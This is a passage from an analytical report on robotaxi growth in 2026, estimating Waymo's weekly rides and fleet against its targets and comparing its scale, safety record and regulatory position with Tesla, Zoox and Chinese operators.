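From there, Waymo would have had to add about 84 cars a day for six weeks to reach its target of 8,000 by the end of December. It added about five or six a day between February and November. New Hyundai vehicles were due to join the fleet in December, according to FutureSearch, but they seem unlikely to arrive that fast.

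### How many rides does Waymo give now?

Alphabet last gave a precise milestone in late April. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that Waymo had passed 500,000 driverless rides a week, "doubling in less than a year." Waymo had first announced the figure in late March, according to FutureSearch. In May it was still aiming for one million, the Miami Herald reported.

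In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) talked about the Ojai but gave no figure for weekly rides, and FutureSearch found none in the October call either. On November 17, a Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch that the service handled "over half a million trips each week," the same milestone Waymo had reported eight months earlier.

Rides may still have grown, since "over half a million" could mean 510,000 or 690,000. But companies like to announce round numbers, and if Waymo had been approaching 750,000, it would probably have mentioned it.

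California's data allow a rough estimate of Waymo's national ridership in September. The state's rides reached a spring peak of 330,400 a week in April, according to Hubbard, about two-thirds of the national figure Alphabet reported that month. In September, California had about 357,000 rides a week. If the state still accounted for two-thirds of the total, Waymo gave about 540,000 rides a week nationwide.

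California's share of rides may have fallen as Waymo opened elsewhere, though. The state had about 57 percent of the cars on September 1, and if cars in other states were just as busy, the national total would have been about 630,000 rides a week. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that cars in the newest cities are as busy as those in California. In February, Waymo gave 400,000 rides a week with 3,000 cars. At the same rate per car, 4,488 cars would give about 600,000. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000.

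Herger's much higher estimate of around four million rides a month, or 920,000 a week, would put Waymo close to its target. It assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, but that number fits California as a whole. If those rides are divided among all of Waymo's cars in the state, the same calculation gives about 570,000 rides a week.

### What would it take to reach one million?

Waymo made its latest statement on November 17, 44 days before the deadline for its target. The table shows the steady weekly growth needed from three possible starting points.

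| Rides a week on November 17 | Growth needed each week |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 11.7% |
| 600,000 | 8.5% |
| 700,000 | 5.8% |

Waymo's fastest reported growth this year was 3.2 percent a week, from 400,000 weekly rides in early February to 500,000 in late March, though some of that may only reflect when Waymo chose to publish its figures. At that pace, Waymo would grow from 600,000 to about 730,000 by the end of December and pass one million in early March 2027. At 5 percent a month, its average between April 2025 and February 2026, it would reach one million in about October 2027.

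Waymo also has too few cars to give one million rides a week. Each of the 4,488 would need to give 32 rides a day. Waymo's own figures for February imply about 19, and Sacra's higher estimate of rides implies 24. At 19 rides a day, Waymo would need about 7,500 cars. That is close to the 8,000 it wanted by December, so missing the fleet target made the ride target very hard to reach.

If California's slow growth continued at its recent pace, the state would reach about 375,000 rides a week by the end of December. To meet its target, Waymo would then need 625,000 rides a week from the rest of the country, up from about 170,000 in April.

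FutureSearch forecasts that the next figure Alphabet reports, in January or February, will be around 650,000, with a 10 percent chance that it will exceed 880,000. That forecast seems about right, if slightly high at the upper end. Waymo's cars stopped using freeways in November, and Bay Area storms then interrupted the service from November 23 until it gradually began to restart two days later.

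### Why has growth in California slowed?

Hubbard's figure of 1,528,823 rides makes September Waymo's busiest month yet in the state, up 50 percent from September 2025. But the weekly rate was only 8 percent above April's.

Both are correct. Weekly rides rose by almost 5 percent a month from September 2025 to April 2026, then by about 1.5 percent a month from April to September. San Diego opened on September 1. If it had 50 cars giving 24 rides a day each, it added about 8,000 rides a week, and without them California's gain since April would be between 5 and 6 percent.

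The most obvious possible cause is the freeway pause from late May to the end of July. It made some trips slower, and riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow trips across town before Waymo had freeway access, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Customers crossing Los Angeles may well choose an Uber that can take the freeway.

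The timing of the freeway pause only partly matches the slowdown in rides. Hubbard's earlier analysis found that growth had already begun to slow in the first quarter, well before the cars left the freeways. Rides were even lower in July and August than in June, although freeway access began to return during that period. Unless the pause drove riders away gradually, something else must have lowered demand in the summer.

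A summer drop in demand is a plausible explanation, because people go on vacation and students leave, but it is hard to confirm from one year of data. The previous summer was also weak, but protests in Los Angeles reduced ridership then, so that summer is a poor guide to a normal season. A summer drop also can't explain why September was only slightly above April.

A shortage of cars is the least convincing explanation for California as a whole. Waymo's fleet kept growing through each disruption, and the cars drove many more miles without a passenger. Cars could still run short when demand peaks, such as on a Friday night. Fleet size is much more likely to be the limit in cities like San Antonio and Tampa, where Waymo has only dozens of cars.

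The remaining explanation is saturation, meaning most people who live in the service area and would pay Waymo's prices already ride as often as they want. Saturation would probably slow growth and leave more cars empty. However, rides rose 24 percent between the summer and September, which wouldn't normally happen in a fully saturated market without lower prices or new territory.

The pause and the summer probably explain most of the dip, and partial saturation explains some of the slower growth that began before it. I am only moderately confident in that split.

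The state publishes no ride counts for individual neighborhoods, so outsiders can't check whether rides have leveled off in the places Waymo has served longest.

The next quarter's data will not show whether Waymo has reached its targets either, because its cars left the freeways again in November. Rides in July and August were 13 percent below April's peak. A second fall of that size would reduce California's weekly rides from 357,000 to about 310,000.

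### Which number best shows Waymo's scale?

Waymo's growth since the funding round looks very different depending on the measure.

| | Early February 2026 | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US markets | 6 | 15 | 150% |
| Cars | 3,000 | 4,488 | 50% |
| Driverless miles a week | Over 4 million | 6 million | Up to 50% |
| Rides a week | Over 400,000 | Over 500,000 | About 25%, probably nearer 50% |

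The number of cities is the easiest target to understand but the least informative, because Tampa, with a few dozen cars, counts as much as the Bay Area, with 1,200. Waymo could reach 20 markets by sending just 30 cars to each of five more cities.

Service area is also an imperfect measure of growth. Waymo's service area in Phoenix is almost three times as large as in Los Angeles, but it has little more than half as many cars there. The area in California's filings more than tripled over the summer, which Hubbard called "a statement of intent more than a measure of growth" because Waymo had not yet started serving much of it.

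The number of cars is a more useful measure because it is hard to exaggerate in a recall filing and it limits how many people Waymo can carry. But a car can spend half its time empty, so adding cars may only raise costs.

Rides are the best single measure available, because each one is a trip that somebody chose to take with Waymo. However, a six-block ride counts as much as a trip to the airport. In California, passengers traveled farther in total in the third quarter than in the second, even though they took fewer rides. Passenger miles would therefore be a better measure, but Waymo doesn't publish them for the whole country, and it has barely updated its ride figures since the spring.

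## How far ahead of Tesla and Zoox is Waymo?

Waymo is still several times larger than Tesla's robotaxi service, and its lead over Amazon's Zoox is even greater. Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a safety monitor in their best week up to mid-October 2026. Waymo's averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, seven times as many, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). But Tesla is catching up quickly, since it had only 14 unsupervised cars in early June.

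### February and December compared

When Waymo launched in four new cities in February, Liedtke described Tesla and Zoox as still testing in only a few places. Both companies grew during the year, but neither publishes most of the figures that Waymo does.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets, February | 10 | Austin and the Bay Area | Las Vegas and San Francisco |
| Markets, December | 15 | At least 6 without monitors | 4, with fares in Las Vegas |
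| Cars, February | 3,000 | Not published | About 50 in September 2025 |
| Cars, December | 4,488 | Over 1,300, by an outside count | About 105 in August |
| Weekly rides, February | Over 400,000 | Not published | Not published, all free |
| Weekly rides, December | Over 500,000 | Not published | Not published |
| Service area, December | About 1,840 square miles | Not published | Not published |
| Person supervising in the car, February | No | In most cars | No |
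| Person supervising in the car, December | No | Not in Austin, unclear elsewhere | No |

The figure of 1,300 Tesla cars comes from Robotaxi Tracker, which combines public data with reports from riders, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. It may include cars that are rarely on the road. In June the project counted only the 31 cars that people had seen in the previous week, Electrek reported.

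Zoox's figures are also hard to compare with Waymo's. Zoox had carried nearly a million "riders" by August, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026), while The Next Web's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* calls them "rides." A family of four traveling together counts as four riders but only one ride. Even if every rider traveled alone, Zoox averaged about 21,000 rides a week in its first eleven months, less than a third of what Waymo gives in a day.

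Driverless miles are the best common measure. Zoox drove about 64,000 a week over those eleven months. Waymo's share of the three companies' total is about 86 percent if we combine that figure with Tesla's best week and Waymo's spring average. It would be about 91 percent using Waymo's latest figure of 6 million miles a week. These shares mix different months and leave out smaller operators.

Tesla and Waymo are much closer in Austin. Tesla reported 438,000 miles there without a monitor in the week ending October 18, while Waymo averaged 406,000 a week from April to June. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared that it "was never a real contest." But Waymo's figure is older because the company publishes its mileage about three months late, and Tesla's had jumped 30 percent from the previous week, when it was well behind Waymo's average.

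### How Tesla removed its safety monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about ten Model Y cars and a flat fare of $4.20. It invited mostly prominent online supporters of the company. An employee rode in each car's passenger seat as a safety monitor, according to S&P Global's *Tesla's new robo-taxi service in Austin invites early customers*. Tesla then gradually removed the monitors.

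| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Austin opens with a monitor in every car |
| January 2026 | First Austin rides without a monitor |
| April 2026 | Dallas and Houston open with unsupervised rides |
| July 2026 | Three Florida cities open |
| August 2026 | Monitors appear to be gone from Austin |
| September 3, 2026 | The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, starts in Austin |
| December 10, 2026 | Planned start of the Cybercab in Miami |

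Tesla reported the Dallas and Houston launches in its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and the Florida launches in its second-quarter results (Tesla, 2026). It opened at least five new areas. In February, its executives had wanted to open seven during the year, according to Fortune (2026).

A company could open a city and still serve few people there. At the end of May, Tesla was authorized to run 42 driverless cars in all of Texas, compared with 577 for Waymo and 317 for Avride. In late October, Tesla was covering an enlarged Houston zone with 34 cars, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026).

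The evidence that Tesla's Austin service went fully driverless comes from riders, who logged 170 trips in 54 cars over two weeks in August. None of those trips had a monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. If 2 percent of all trips still had one, a random sample of 170 would almost certainly have included at least one of them. The result is convincing even though people who log their rides aren't a random sample.

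### What do Tesla's crash reports show?

Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA by mid-February 2026, in an estimated 800,000 miles of driving. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which would make Tesla's crash rate almost nine times as high.

That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because Tesla's count includes minor bumps. The IIHS study found that 18 percent of Waymo's crashes were worth reporting to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had two or three such crashes, or 3.2 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

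Waymo is a better comparison because it files the same kind of report. The IIHS figures imply that Waymo had about 7 reported crashes of any severity per million miles. Tesla had 17.5, about two and a half times Waymo's rate, even though most of its cars had a monitor aboard. Tesla's mileage is an estimate and its rate is based on only 14 crashes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

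Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can assess Tesla's crashes much better than this, because NHTSA withholds the description of every one as confidential business information at Tesla's request, while Waymo and Zoox publish theirs. Tesla also took five months to update one report to say that the crash had caused minor injuries and a hospital visit.

Tesla later announced "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles across six cities, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Even if Tesla counts every injury as "notable", this is very weak evidence of safety, because human drivers in Austin would have had only about one injury crash over that distance by Waymo's benchmark, and about half of one at the IIHS rate.

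On December 2, Tesla said its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. At the same rates, human drivers would have had between 14 and 33 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a useful comparison. But Tesla did not say how many of the miles were supervised, and nobody can repeat the IIHS method without descriptions of the crashes.

NHTSA is also considering a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. This is at an earlier stage than the Waymo investigations, although Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls it a probe. NHTSA received a petition with three videos in September and opened a file on October 9 to decide whether to investigate. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries.

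*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports fatal crashes, found in federal records, that involved Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Those systems need a person to supervise them, so the deaths don't belong in a comparison of robotaxis.

### Why Zoox needed an exemption

Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat. Four passengers sit in two rows facing each other, and the vehicle can drive in either direction. But federal safety standards require equipment that only a driver would use, such as mirrors and a brake pedal. Waymo's Jaguars came from the factory as ordinary cars, so they already had that equipment.

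A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption if its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. In August 2025 the agency gave Zoox a demonstration exemption, and the next month Zoox began free public rides at selected stops on the Las Vegas Strip, with about 50 vehicles there and in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Zoox expected to start charging in early 2026 (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*).

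The commercial exemption took longer, coming into force on July 31, 2026. It covers parts of eight standards for two years (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox began charging in Las Vegas on August 10, at prices similar to the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing apps. It added the airport in September (Fox Business, *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*, 2026). Waymo opened in the same city less than two weeks later, with more than 100,000 people signed up, Popa reported.

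The exemption requires Zoox to keep its vehicles off roads with speed limits above 45 mph and out of heavy rain and snow, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. It also requires Zoox's remote operators to be in the United States, according to CarScoops' *Amazon’s Zoox Can Now Charge For Rides* (2026). About half of Waymo's remote agents are in the Philippines, so Waymo could not meet that condition without moving their work.

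Zoox still needs permits from the California DMV and the CPUC before it can charge for rides in the state, InsideEVs reported. In early December it extended its San Francisco service to eight more neighborhoods, but only for people it admits from a waitlist, according to Maxwell (2026), *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*.

Zoox had built a little over 100 vehicles by August. Its factory in Hayward, California, can reportedly build 10,000 a year, but the exemption allows only 2,500. Even if Zoox built every vehicle it is allowed, it would have about 5,000 by the end of July 2028, roughly the size of Waymo's fleet now.

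### Why Tesla didn't ask for one

The Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, but Tesla certified it without an exemption. Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks afterward. Tesla told the agency that its Cybercabs meet all "applicable" standards. On September 3, the day the cars began commercial service, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla reached that conclusion and how much Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

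NHTSA is now rewriting several of its rules about drivers' controls, which suggests that they currently apply to cars without drivers, though Tesla could argue that they make no sense for such cars. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said of the current lighting standard that "a vehicle must have manual controls to meet the requirements" (Morrison, *SAE ATS Keynote*). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but its public reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

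The audit's outcome matters because Tesla can deploy any number of self-certified Cybercabs, but only 2,500 a year if it needs an exemption like Zoox's. Tesla could still use Model Ys with steering wheels, and NHTSA's new rules may eventually make exemptions unnecessary, so the audit is more likely to slow Tesla than to stop it.

None of this tests how well either company's software drives. In its Zoox decision, NHTSA noted that it has no performance requirements for automated driving systems. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, who thinks this makes it easier for Tesla to certify a camera-only car. NHTSA hopes to develop its first performance requirements for these systems within three years.

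### Does a robotaxi need lidar?

Tesla's software learns to drive directly from camera images, so it has to estimate the distances that lidar would measure. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, says the unsupervised rides prove that "so-called experts" were wrong to insist on lidar, radar and detailed maps. Waymo argues that its overlapping sensors are what make driverless service safe.

Tesla runs a driverless service in several cities without lidar, which many people thought impossible. This disproves the strongest version of Waymo's argument, that a driverless service needs lidar. But Tesla hasn't shown that its service is as safe as Waymo's, and the crash reports up to February suggest that it wasn't.

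Waymo's record doesn't prove that lidar causes its low crash rate. Its cars also use radar and detailed maps, and the company has done many more years of driverless testing. Nobody has run the same software with and without lidar on public roads.

Individual failures don't show how far ahead Waymo is. In August a passenger filmed a Tesla driving straight through a line of plastic bollards that had been there since at least February 2024. Lidar is good at measuring the position of such thin posts. But Waymo's cars have lidar and still drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, and the one in San Antonio detected the floodwater before driving into it. Zoox, which also uses lidar, recalled its whole fleet in July after one vehicle drove into heavy smoke at a fire.

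Lidar probably makes the cars safer, especially at night and in glare, but by an unknown amount. It can't correct a bad decision about something the car has already detected. Tesla could provide much better evidence by publishing its crash descriptions.

### Can cheap cars overtake Waymo?

Tesla's business case rests on building robotaxis cheaply and in enormous numbers. Musk said in 2024 that a Cybercab would cost less than $30,000. Spread over four years, that is less than $7,500 a year, compared with an estimated $25,000 a year for Waymo's Ojai.

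Tesla's price advantage shrinks if its cars drive fewer miles than Waymo's, though. In October NHTSA estimated that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis. If so, each averaged about 80 miles a day without a monitor in the company's best week, while Waymo's cars averaged about 190 in February. At those distances, a $30,000 Cybercab would lose about 26 cents of value per mile, and an Ojai about 36 cents. The Cybercab would cost 70 percent less to buy but lose only 28 percent less value per mile. Tesla's cars may drive more than this, because the mileage leaves out supervised driving.

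Lidar also costs much less than it used to. Baidu, China's largest robotaxi operator, says its RT6 costs less than $30,000, including lidar. Waymo can't easily match that price because of American tariffs and political opposition to Chinese vehicles, but the RT6 shows that a cheap robotaxi can include lidar.

Tesla's argument about numbers is stronger. Its fleet grew from 31 active cars in June to more than 1,300 in December, or about seven a day, which is slightly faster than Waymo's growth, though the two counts may not use the same method. Tesla clearly has the factories to expand much faster, since it already has about 9 million cars on the road, according to Axios. Its robotaxi service is probably limited by how many places Tesla trusts the software to drive alone.

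Tesla has said that its unsupervised mileage grew by at least 10 percent a week for months. If it kept growing 10 percent a week from mid-October, Tesla would reach Waymo's current 6 million miles a week in April 2027. At 5 percent a week, it would take until late September 2027. Both dates assume that Waymo stops growing, and 10 percent a week gets harder to sustain as the fleet gets larger.

The December announcement is weak evidence that the fast growth continued. Tesla had driven about one million unsupervised miles when the Cybercab launched, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. To reach 10 million unsupervised miles by December 2, it would have needed to average at least 840,000 miles a week after mid-October. Either its growth stayed above 10 percent a week or the total includes supervised miles.

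Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles, while Tesla took less than 18 months. But Waymo spent much of that decade on research, and Tesla began its service with years of data from its customers' cars. Tesla's next stage is less certain, as Musk's pay package includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, almost 800 times the current fleet.

Tesla also says customers may receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026. In principle, privately owned cars could expand the fleet without Tesla paying for them. But an owner can't supervise a car with no steering wheel, and Dow (2026) argues in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers couldn't use it at all.

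Zoox is taking a slower approach. It builds its own vehicles, runs its own depots and expects to spend tens of billions of dollars. This could let it keep more of each fare than Waymo does when working with Uber or Lyft, but with about 100 vehicles, Zoox has not yet tested whether it will.

### Is Waymo also ahead of the Chinese companies?

Waymo does not have a lead worldwide comparable to its lead in the United States. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides from July to September 2025, or nearly 240,000 a week, and more than 250,000 in its best week that October. Waymo averaged about 290,000 rides a week over 2025. The two services were therefore similar in size a year ago, and Baidu was in more cities (22, including those outside mainland China).

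Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. That fleet would be bigger than Tesla's and about two-thirds the size of Waymo's. WeRide, a third company, already runs driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi, while Waymo has not yet opened a service abroad.

These numbers are too old to show who is ahead now, and the companies may define a driverless ride or an active car differently. Waymo and Baidu also hardly compete for the same passengers, since Waymo has no service in China and American rules on Chinese vehicle technology keep Baidu out of the United States. London may be the first city where the two compete directly, if both get permits.
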